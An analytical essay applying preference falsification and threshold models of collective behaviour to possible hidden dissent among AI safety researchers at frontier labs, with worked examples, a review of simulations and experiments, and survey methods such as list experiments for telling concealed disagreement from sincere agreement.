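# Preference falsification and dissent cascades among AI safety researchers at frontier labs

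## The researchers, their employers and the views they may not voice

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable models. These companies therefore pay salaries and stock to some of the people best placed to judge their plans.

Preference falsification, a term from the social scientist Timur Kuran, means misrepresenting one's private view because of perceived social or material pressure. When many people do it at once, a group can look united while most of its members have doubts, and that apparent unity can collapse quickly once a few of them speak. Whether this happens at frontier labs is an open question. A simpler explanation for any silence among the researchers is that most of them agree with their employers.

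### Who they are and how many

Some safety researchers work on alignment, where they try to get a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Others work on interpretability, the study of how language models work internally. Anthropic presents interpretability as a foundation for safety. The company also has a Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, and a Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people.

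Nobody knows exactly how many safety researchers work at frontier labs. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the technical side of the field had 604 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations. Anthropic had 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together about 15% of the total (xAI is not on the list). The UK government's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any single lab. On a separate list of roughly 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 10 each.

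McAleese acknowledges that these figures are guesses. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then chose a number by intuition. He counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. One commenter estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years' figures were all upward, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100% too low.

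A second count gives much larger numbers for the labs. A Bloomberg columnist asked the labs for staffing figures in early 2026, got none, and turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure. Glass.ai's broad count included temporary fellows, participants in bug bounty programmes and people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic said safety work runs through all its key teams, so a count of safety staff misses many people whose day job is reducing risk.

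Replacing McAleese's numbers for the same companies with Glass.ai's count of 373 would raise the labs' share of the technical field from 15% to about 40%. The higher figure is probably too high because it uses a generous definition inside the labs and a strict one outside, unless the labs are right that even 373 is an undercount. Either way, most of the field works elsewhere and can criticise the labs without criticising an employer, though outsiders usually can't see unreleased models or internal decisions. Safety teams at the labs are also small. In a team of 40, people know each other and a single resignation is hard to miss.

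### The bet the labs share

Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, yet it develops AI itself. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, the company calls this "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic also writes that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

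The policy part rests on the view that political institutions respond slowly to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree so slow that he needs a day to say hello. On this view, a company at the frontier can see what is coming and tell governments while there is still time to act.

The bet depends on the "if" and on how a careful lab affects the race. It looks sound if a careful company takes a place that a careless one would otherwise hold, but a company that merely adds to the competition may speed everyone up. Once revenue counts as a means to safety, almost any product launch can also be defended on safety grounds, so a researcher who opposes a launch may have to argue against the whole strategy.

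OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who distrusted the lab that was ahead at the time. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, which they described as dangerous corporate control of AI. Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 because, Mint recounts, he thought Altman's company had become too commercial.

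The resemblance has limits. Anthropic makes safety its identity, though it also sought and won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million while refusing domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI long resisted new regulation, then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. It is less clear how far Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI accept Anthropic's reasoning. Google DeepMind told the Bloomberg columnist that safety had always been a top priority, and xAI did not reply.

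The strategy has also shifted. In September 2026 the heads of some frontier labs called for a slowdown in development (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Neither step requires a lab to fall behind its competitors, since a slowdown that every lab joins leaves their relative positions unchanged. But what counts as dissent has changed. A researcher who asked for a slower pace in the spring may have been disagreeing with management, and by mid-September the chief executive might have been asking for it too.

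### Four different disagreements

"Dissent" at a lab can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

A researcher may disagree about the size of the risk, which is often the least rebellious of the four disagreements. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* noted that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its IPO prospectus. An employee who says that AI could kill everyone is therefore repeating something the company has told investors. Employees can still disagree with executives about how large the risk is, and several at frontier labs told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the dangers are.

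Whether to race is a separate question from how great the danger is. Someone can support racing because they think the danger is enormous, since that makes it more important who leads. Others draw the opposite conclusion. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described AI companies as racing towards catastrophe, and current staff publicly endorsed this view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, some researchers at the labs want to pause the training of more powerful models, and executives are divided on whether to continue.

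Researchers may also object to particular company decisions. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential for manipulating its users, and one could share her objection while approving of everything else OpenAI does. Wiblin attacked Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* because the government could halt a training run only by proving an imminent risk to one federal court in Washington, and because each stop order would lapse after 45 days. An Anthropic employee might find the draft indefensible and still believe in the company's overall strategy.

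Finally, opposing the race does not settle whether a person should work at a lab. Wiblin wants staff inside the companies to object "loudly and clearly", and he thinks they have leverage because the companies fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. A person who accepts that argument can stay at a lab and oppose the strategy from within.

A researcher who is silent on one point is not necessarily silent on others. A safety researcher who posts every week about extinction may never have said in public whether the company should be racing, so it is a mistake to read the posts as open dissent. It is also a mistake to assume that a researcher who never criticises the strategy privately opposes it and is afraid to say so.

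### Private views and public stances

Kuran defined his terms in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what the person conveys to others. Falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one, in the passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. These definitions need to be slightly broader for labs, where the pressure can be material (a job, unvested stock) as well as social.

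A hypothetical researcher works at a lab that is about to start a large training run. Her private view, meaning what she would say if it had no consequences, is that the run should wait six months. Her public stance is whatever she says, signs or leaves unsaid where others can see it, such as a thumbs-up under the announcement of the run. If she gave the thumbs-up to avoid looking disloyal, she falsified her preference. Reading the announcement and posting nothing would be self-censorship, a weaker act because she would be withholding her view without stating a false one.

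Everyday usage often conflates silence with false endorsement. A short explainer in The Hindu, for example, applies Kuran's term even to people who merely keep their thoughts to themselves. The distinction matters here because silence has many innocent causes. The researcher may be busy or undecided, or she may think the run is fine. A false endorsement is stronger evidence of pressure than silence, but it is harder to detect because it looks like a sincere one from outside.

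Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. For example, 25 researchers on a team of 30 may want the run to wait, but each of them sees 29 quiet colleagues and concludes that she is nearly alone. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A show of hands at the team meeting would make the researchers' views common knowledge, because everyone would see the hands and see that the others saw them too. An anonymous survey whose results went only to management would not, even if all 30 answered it honestly.

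The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation one disagrees with "exit" and objecting from within "voice". The researcher who resigns over the run chooses exit, and the one who writes to the leadership asking for a delay chooses voice. Someone who resigns and publishes the reasons, in what is usually called a departure letter, both leaves and objects.

### Team, company, public

Researchers at a lab have three audiences for their views, namely their own team, the whole company and the public, and they can speak freely to their team while hiding the same view from the public. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, shared his resignation letter with colleagues and then posted it on X in February 2026. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values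 govern our actions", but did not specify why he was leaving. Outsiders learned of his unease as he left, but could not know what he had told his team before then.

Views expressed inside the labs sometimes reach the public. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for its report, summarised by Mint, on the division inside the labs. Most readers will never learn who they were, and a colleague who shares their views still does not know whom to approach. Internal messages can also become public years later. While at OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, Amodei reportedly suggested immersive video games as an answer to unrest over jobs lost to AI. The idea circulated in internal Slack messages, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed it years afterwards. Anyone who writes to the whole company therefore has reason to think the public may read the message.

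Some lab researchers do speak out. Curi describes an elite group who are outspoken online and often clash with company strategy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition on pacing the frontier. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" internally and that its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology.

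That is evidence against total silence, but it comes mostly from people in an unusual position. The best machine learning researchers are very scarce, and Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. A company hesitates to punish someone it cannot replace. Curi's account does not establish whether a safety researcher two years into the job has the same freedom. It also reports that OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. That is a different charge from criticising the company, but colleagues deciding whether to speak may not distinguish between the two as OpenAI does.

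The public record therefore contains both loud disagreement and long periods of quiet, sometimes at the same company within the same year. Shifts between the two tend to be sudden. If each researcher decided alone, weighing their private views against the personal risk of speaking, criticism should grow or fade about as gradually as the worries and risks do. Sudden change is easier to explain if each researcher also watches how many others have already spoken.

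## How a threshold model of dissent works

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person acts too. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture. The idea extends easily to criticising an employer.

### One person's threshold

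Take the researcher who privately thinks a training run should wait six months. Saying so has some value to her, because she dislikes hiding what she thinks. Call that value *e*. Speaking also has a cost, which is highest when she is alone and shrinks as colleagues join in. Let *r* be the share of the group already speaking, from 0 to 1, and let the cost be *k*(1 − *r*). A lone critic pays the full *k*, and someone who joins when half the group is speaking pays half of it. She speaks when the value of honesty is at least as large as the cost:

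*e* ≥ *k*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to *r* ≥ 1 − *e*/*k*

Her threshold is therefore 1 − *e*/*k*. If *e* is 4 and *k* is 10, she waits until 60% of the group is speaking. If the company doubles *k* to 20, she waits for 80%. When *e* exceeds *k*, the formula gives a negative number and her threshold is 0, so she speaks even if nobody else does. Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *e* to *k*, a frightened person with a strong objection can have the same threshold as a relaxed person with a mild one.

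Someone who agrees with the training run has no objection to voice, so their *e* is zero or negative, their threshold is 1 or higher, and in practice they never criticize the run.

A person's threshold depends on their situation as much as on who they are. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, and by the same reasoning a junior safety researcher should have a higher threshold than a prominent one the company cannot replace. He also stressed that a threshold describes only how a person behaves, not what they think is right.

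The formula simplifies the model in Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which he wrote to explain why revolutions surprise everyone. A person who takes a public position might gain or lose in three ways. Other people reward or punish the position, which affects the person's reputation. The person loses some integrity by hiding a private view. And the position might help bring about a better or worse social order. Kuran leaves out this last component because one person in a large society has almost no influence on the outcome, so the calculation is reputation plus integrity.

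Both terms of the simple formula have counterparts in Kuran's version. He places private views on a scale *x* from 0 (wholly with the government) to 1 (wholly with the opposition), and a function *N* gives the satisfaction of taking a public position close to one's own. Siding with the opposition yields *N*(*x*) and siding with the government yields *N*(1 − *x*), so *e* is *N*(*x*) − *N*(1 − *x*), which is positive when *x* is above the midpoint and negative when it is below. The term *k*(1 − *r*) is the reputation a person gives up by deserting the government, if the government's rewards are proportional to its support and the opposition offers none.

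That last assumption departs from Kuran's model, in which the opposition also rewards its supporters, and rewards them more as it grows. Late in a revolution, people in his model may therefore join the winning side while privately preferring the old regime. In the simple formula, the penalty for criticism can fall to zero but never becomes a reward, so nobody criticises insincerely. If criticising management became fashionable at a lab, the formula would overstate how many critics were sincere.

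Leaving out the third component is also easier to defend for a country than for a lab, because one senior researcher in a team of 40 might change a decision.

### From one person to the group

A list of everyone's thresholds is enough to work out how many people end up speaking. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below *r*. If 20% are speaking today, then everyone with a threshold of 20% or less will speak tomorrow, so the next period's share is *F*(0.2). In general, the share in each period is *F* of the share in the period before. The process comes to rest when the two are equal:

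*r* = *F*(*r*)

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

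The members of one group can be more willing to act, on average, than those of another, yet fewer of them may do so. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Each person would act if one other person did, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 has a higher average threshold, 49.5, yet everyone in it riots.

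In a lab the group would be smaller, such as a team of ten in which everyone faces a penalty *k* of 10 for criticising the training run. Two members value honesty (*e*) at 10 or more and criticise the run regardless of what others do. Two others value it at 7, two at 6, one at 5 and one at 4. The last two agree with the run, so their *e* is zero. In order, the thresholds are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 1. The two critics make up 20% of the team, but the next two members need 30%, so no one else joins. Then one of the two members with an *e* of 7 reads an internal test result that alarms her, which raises her *e* to 8 and lowers her threshold to 0.2.

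| Round | Already speaking | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The two with a threshold of 0 |
| 2 | 2 | The researcher who read the test result |
| 3 | 3 | The remaining person at 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | The two at 0.4 |
| 5 | 6 | The people at 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 | Nobody |

Eight of the ten now criticise the run, although only one has changed her mind, and only slightly. Cutting *k* from 10 to 8.75 for the whole team would have had the same effect, even if she had never seen the test result. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) uses a ten-person society to make a similar point about the East European revolutions of 1989.

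On a graph of *F*(*r*) against *r*, the resting points are where the curve meets the diagonal, since *F*(*r*) equals *r* there. A resting point is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above. If a few extra people speak, *F*(*r*) is then lower than *r*, so too few people have thresholds low enough to sustain the new level, and the share falls back. A resting point is unstable, and so a tipping point, if the curve crosses from below. A few extra speakers then prompt an even larger number to join them, and the share climbs to the next stable point. If a few speakers stop instead, the share falls to the stable point below, which may be silence.

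In one of Kuran's cases, support for the opposition is stable at 0 and 80% of the population, with a tipping point at 50%. If people expect 40% to side with the opposition, both expectations and support fall to zero. If they expect 60%, support grows to 80%. In another case, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, which lowers the tipping point to 20% and raises the upper stable point to 100%. Kuran measures hidden instability, or "revolutionary potential", by subtracting the jump in expectations needed to start a revolution from the revolution's possible size. The first case scores 0.3 and the second 0.8, even though both countries look the same beforehand, with no public opposition.

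He also finds that a change in private opinion can prepare a revolution without starting one. In another of his cases, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change, but nobody says so because even the most committed would lose too much by going first. Under the simple formula, by contrast, a person whose *e* rises above *k* will speak alone. But in both versions, worry inside a lab can grow for months without changing what its staff say publicly.

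Chance differences in who belongs to a group can matter as much as its members' opinions. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common. In 37% of draws, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so only that person acts. At most one person therefore acts in over half the crowds, even though the population has the same mix of thresholds as the crowd in the square, where everyone rioted. Two labs that hire from the same pool of researchers could likewise differ sharply in open dissent just because of who took which job.

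The uniform spread of thresholds in these examples is artificial, but Granovetter got an equally abrupt result from a bell curve. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, the final number of rioters climbs gradually to about six as the standard deviation rises to roughly 12.2, but nearly everyone joins when the standard deviation is slightly higher.

### Surprise beforehand, inevitability afterwards

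Before the alarming test result, an observer of the team of ten would have seen two critics and eight quiet colleagues. Neither management nor the critics could have known that one small change would lead most of the team to dissent openly. Each of the six who later joined the critics knew their own threshold but not everyone else's.

Kuran collected examples of the same failure of foresight. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks. These people had good information and every reason to judge correctly, but they did not know what others would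 do once dissent became safer.

Afterwards, a cascade looks inevitable. It brings years of hidden grievances into the open, and a historian can build an explanation out of almost any of them. Kuran blames two mental shortcuts in particular. People rely on the information that comes to mind most easily, and after a revolution they remember the earlier strikes and complaints far better than the signs of calm. People also expect large events to have large causes, so a small accident seems too trivial to explain them. Participants add to the sense of inevitability by exaggerating how early they turned against the old order. A journalist who interviewed the eight critics in the team of ten would hear eight sincere objections, most of them older than the test result, and might reasonably conclude that the revolt had been coming for a long time.

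This makes the theory awkward to test. *Now out of Never* predicts that political revolutions will continue to surprise the world. On that view, each new surprise supports the theory, and failing to forecast one doesn't count against it. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that people can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising. Beforehand, a nation of people hiding their views looks the same as a nation of contented citizens.

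His objection applies directly to labs. A second team of ten might have two outspoken critics and eight members who honestly support the training run. Its public record would match the first team's before the test result, with both teams at a resting point of 20%. A threshold model can show how fear might keep the other eight silent, but their silence is not evidence that fear caused it.

The theory still rules some things out. Granovetter accepted that a threshold model has little use if most thresholds are at 0 or 100%, because people then decide independently. The model also requires people to join in response to news about how many others are taking part. Evidence about private views from before a cascade, such as a secret ballot or an anonymous survey, could distinguish the two teams. Kuran hoped that better survey methods would make revolutionary potential measurable, but he saw that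 announcing a high potential could set off the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it.

### Simulations and experiments

Granovetter describes an early attempt to predict real outcomes from thresholds. In a 1977 dissertation, David Dozier used records from 23 Korean villages of the month each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973, if she did. He estimated each woman's threshold from the order of adoption. He used 18 villages to relate thresholds to the women's characteristics, then predicted what had happened in the other five. His predictions were worse than those from ordinary regression when the characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost completely accurate. Granovetter urged caution because nobody could have measured some of those characteristics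 before the women made their choices. There is no comparable record of which lab researchers spoke, and in what order, across many similar groups.

Most later tests use simulated people. Lustick and Miodownik (2020), in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, turned Kuran's theory into a computer model, for which they had to specify details he had left open. They varied how much of the population's behaviour each simulated citizen could see, setting this separately for citizens more and less inclined to express opposition. With some refinements, the model produced the rare but sweeping cascades that Kuran set out to explain. How likely a cascade was and how far it spread depended much more on how much of the population the early followers could see than on the influence of the first movers.

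Seeing only a few colleagues can make dissent look larger than it is or hide it completely. One critic among five visible colleagues is 20% of what a person sees, while the same critic among 100 is 1%. Friendship can also change how large dissent looks. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50% faces a crowd in which 48 of 100 people have joined. She would hold back, but 15 of her 20 friends in the crowd have joined. If she counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. For a lab researcher, a few outspoken people on her own team may matter more than a larger number elsewhere in the company.

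*An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution* (Makowsky and Rubin, 2011) reports a larger set of simulations, with 42,000 runs of a model that places 1,600 citizens on a grid. Each citizen weighed private preferences against the demands of two authorities and the behaviour of eight other citizens. Partway through each run, a shock made between 10% and 100% of the citizens care more about their own preferences. The authorities' response changed abruptly at certain shock sizes rather than in proportion to the shock, and smaller shocks were enough to trigger these changes when citizens could form connections over longer distances.

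These models mostly assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko reran Granovetter's model with people who sometimes act too early or too late, deviating about 3% of the time on average, and who can also drop out again. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from the bell curve that Granovetter had found so delicate. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With occasional deviations, practically all of them reached full participation within 25 rounds, because wherever a gap between thresholds would have stopped the cascade, someone eventually acted early and kept it going.

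The result depends on group size. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds. In groups of ten, outcomes stayed almost as scattered as with exact thresholds, with the standard deviation across groups falling only from 27 to 21 percentage points after 100 rounds. Macy and Evtushenko also found that erratic behaviour could start a cascade that would otherwise have failed, but never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded. An unexpected outburst is therefore more likely to result from someone acting out of character, and an unexpected silence from who is in the group. Safety teams at labs are closer in size to the small groups, so the model, if it applies to them at all, predicts their outcomes less reliably than those of large groups.

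Simulations show what follows from their assumptions, but those assumptions can be wrong about people. The best-known laboratory evidence on tipping comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited ten groups of 20 participants and paid them to agree on a linguistic norm, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Once a group had settled on its norm, the experimenters' confederates tried to replace it. The experimenters assigned participants at random, let everyone interact with everyone else and varied the confederates' share of the population, according to their *Supplementary Materials* (2018).

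The minority consistently overturned the norm once it reached about a quarter of the group. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this figure with the 51% that classical stability analysis would require. This is good evidence that tipping points exist in human groups and that a committed minority can cross them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about dissent at work. Participants were paid to match each other, so they had a reason to follow any change that seemed to be catching on. They had no private conviction to hide and no job to lose. The 25% figure does not transfer either, because a tipping point depends on the distribution of thresholds in the group. In the team of ten, the third critic made the difference, but another team might need six.

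### Does company always make speaking easier?

The account so far assumes that people become more willing to act as others join. Davide Cantoni and colleagues found the opposite in a field experiment with university students in Hong Kong. They asked students whether they planned to join an upcoming anti-authoritarian protest and how many others they expected to take part. Just before the protest, they gave a random selection of the students truthful information about other students' plans. Those who came to expect a larger turnout were less likely to go. A likely reason is free-riding. One more marcher adds little to a march that will be large anyway, so a student who supports the cause can spend the day on something else.

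The threshold formula can accommodate this, but at a price. Let *b* be the value of adding one's voice when nobody else is speaking, and suppose it shrinks in the same proportion as the cost. A person now speaks when

*e* + *b*(1 − *r*) ≥ *k*(1 − *r*), or *e* ≥ (*k* − *b*)(1 − *r*)

As long as *k* is larger than *b*, everyone still has an ordinary threshold, only a lower one. If *b* is larger than *k*, anyone who finds taking part a chore (a negative *e*) joins when few others have and stays at home when many have. Granovetter anticipated part of this when he described cautious people who might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90%, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. He noted that with such people in the group, the process may never settle.

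Which case applies to a lab depends on what the researcher risks and what she could add. A lone critic may put her job and unvested stock at risk, so *k* is probably large for her, and having other critics beside her should make it easier to speak. Once several colleagues have published the same warning, another one adds little. She may then stay quiet even though she is neither afraid nor in agreement with her employer, which makes it harder to sort silent researchers into those two groups.

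Slee has a different objection to the same assumption. In cascade models, larger protests are usually safer. He thinks this is weak, because a government can ignore a small protest in calm times but not a big one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. People may join large protests because large protests matter more.

The assumption is more plausible for a company, at least where the critics are hard to replace. A company can fire one researcher with little disruption, but firing a hundred could cripple a research programme. Still, it may decide it can do without a whole team. Working as a group did not keep OpenAI's Superalignment team from being dissolved, whatever the company's reasons. The penalty for speaking might therefore fall as the first few colleagues join and rise again when management starts to see a faction, a pattern that a single formula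 such as *k*(1 − *r*) cannot describe.

### Who organises the cascade

Slee argues more broadly that cascade theories neglect organisations. Their simulated people watch neighbours and update, but do not belong to unions or churches, build trust over years or choose a symbolic date for a march. He thinks this is largely because networks and thresholds are easy to model and identity is not, and that the theories therefore treat a lack of information as the main obstacle to revolt without having shown that it is.

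The charge applies more to some of these models than to others. Kuran gives leaders a substantial role. They can publicise hidden discontent, so that people expect a larger share of the population to join. They can also change private opinions and make joining more rewarding or staying out more dangerous. Khomeini did all of this and took particular care to persuade soldiers, whose choices mattered more than those of ordinary citizens. But Kuran also warns against exaggerating the power of leaders, since a generation of talented leaders may fail if too few people are ready to follow.

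Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, presents a formal model in which an organised revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change what ordinary people believe about the level of anti-government feeling. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not, so one theory can include both organisation and tipping. The vanguard supplies information about other people, which cascade theories already emphasise. Slee could fairly answer that this still leaves out loyalty, trust and shared identity.

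His criticism has a practical use for labs. Somebody had to draft the employees' petition on pacing the frontier, choose a demand that many people could accept and find the first signatories. The choice of demand alone changes every threshold, because signing a mild text is less risky than signing a harsh one. Organisers can also collect names privately and publish them together, so that nobody has to be the first visible critic. Everyone then learns at the same moment that the others have signed, which creates the common knowledge that joint action may require. In Granovetter's model, a team with no one at threshold 0 would never speak up, but a colleague who approached each member individually could still persuade them to.

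## How to tell hidden disagreement from real agreement

Only evidence about private views can distinguish a team that stays silent out of fear from one that really agrees with its employer. That evidence might come from an anonymous survey or from what people say once their employer can no longer hurt them.

Staff may honestly support their company for three reasons. People who disagreed may never have joined, or may have left. The company's arguments may have convinced the staff, or their beliefs may have shifted over the years to fit the job. Hidden disagreement is a fourth possible explanation for a quiet workforce, and all four could be true of different people at the same lab.

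### The case for each explanation

Some people at the labs criticise them only when nobody can identify them. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. Mills (2026) relied on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some disagreement is therefore hidden from the public, but nobody knows how many colleagues share these views and have not spoken to a reporter. Mills's sources could be the boldest members of a majority that otherwise stays silent, or they could be most of the dissenters.

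Selection can produce agreement within a lab even when nobody is afraid to disagree. Suppose a lab offers jobs to 100 researchers, 60 of whom think it should stop training more powerful models. Of the 40 who support the training, 30 accept. Of the 60 who oppose it, 15 accept. Two thirds of the lab's 45 new researchers now support its plans, although most of the people it approached did not, and nobody has lied or changed their mind. When critics resign, the average level of agreement among the remaining staff also rises slightly. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a growing group of employees who have quit in protest, including David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports.

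Lab staff would probably say that they agree because they have been persuaded. They can see unreleased models and internal safety work, so they may know things that would reassure an outsider. Mowshowitz, who talks to people at several labs, finds a greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than elsewhere. He also says many people at the company expect to "muddle through" because it is better run than its rivals, and regard the remaining problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks they are badly wrong, so he has little reason to exaggerate their confidence. But he writes about these conversations, and employees who know that may speak less openly to him.

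A safety researcher can also find the work worthwhile without sharing the worst fears about AI. By Mowshowitz's account, Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction. He left because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough about more mundane dangers. Someone who expects a lab to train its next model regardless may also sincerely believe that testing it is the most useful thing they can do.

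Gradual change of belief is the hardest explanation to rule out because the person it describes is sincere. A researcher joins a lab with doubts, defends the decision to friends, works on a product launch and watches her stock rise. Each step is more comfortable if she worries a little less. After three years she may honestly support a strategy she would have rejected at her interview. The same process can affect critics, since someone paid by an organisation that warns about AI has reasons to keep worrying.

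### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Anonymous survey of current staff | After leaving | After selling their equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden disagreement | More criticism than in public | Criticism soon afterwards, based on views they already held | More criticism, if the stock was keeping them quiet |
| Selection | As little criticism as in public, and less than among researchers who turned the lab down | Criticism from people who quit over a disagreement, but little from those who left for other reasons | No change |
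| Sincere persuasion | As little criticism as in public | Continued agreement, unless the evidence changes | No change |
| Belief that shifts to fit the job | As little criticism as in public | Agreement at first, then growing doubts | Slowly growing doubts, if the stock influenced the belief |

An anonymous survey can reveal hidden disagreement, but it cannot show why people agree. Comparing staff with researchers who turned down a job at the lab would help show whether people who already agreed with the lab were more likely to join. Asking new employees for their views on their first day and again two years later would show whether those views had changed. Comparing staff with outside evaluators who see the same evidence but own no stock could then help separate persuasion from a shift that merely suits the job.

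Former employees' statements are harder to interpret. Those who publish their reasons for leaving mostly had a complaint, which both selection and hidden disagreement predict. People who left for unrelated reasons, such as a spouse finding work in another city, would be more informative. Disagreeing for two years before resigning suggests concealment, whereas quitting within weeks of a change of mind suggests selection. But people tend to exaggerate how early they turned against something, as Kuran noted of revolutions, so a dated message to a friend is better evidence than a recollection.

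Selling equity is a cleaner test in principle, since the person's job and colleagues can stay the same while their financial stake shrinks. But people choose when to sell, and may do so because they have already lost faith in the company. A sale open to all staff on a fixed date would partly solve this. Silence afterwards still wouldn't prove agreement, because someone with no stock left may fear for their next job or have signed a contract that forbids criticism.

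### How a list experiment works

An anonymous survey reveals private views only if people trust that it is anonymous. On a team of 40, a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. A list experiment hides each person's answer even from whoever runs the survey. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) explains the procedure. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. A random half see one additional, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

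A survey could randomly split 200 lab researchers into two equal groups and ask each person only how many statements on a list they agree with. One group sees four statements about remote work, office locations, publishing and the canteen. The other sees the same four plus "My company should stop training more powerful models". A researcher who answers "3" does not reveal which three. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of the researchers agree with the added statement, because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance. If only 15% say yes when asked directly, roughly 25% hold the view but conceal it.

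The method assumes that people count honestly and that the added statement doesn't change their answers to the others. It also fails to protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since a count of 5 reveals that they agree with the added one. The ordinary statements therefore need to be chosen so that few people would agree with all of them. Even a good list may not reassure someone who suspects that their employer monitors their laptop.

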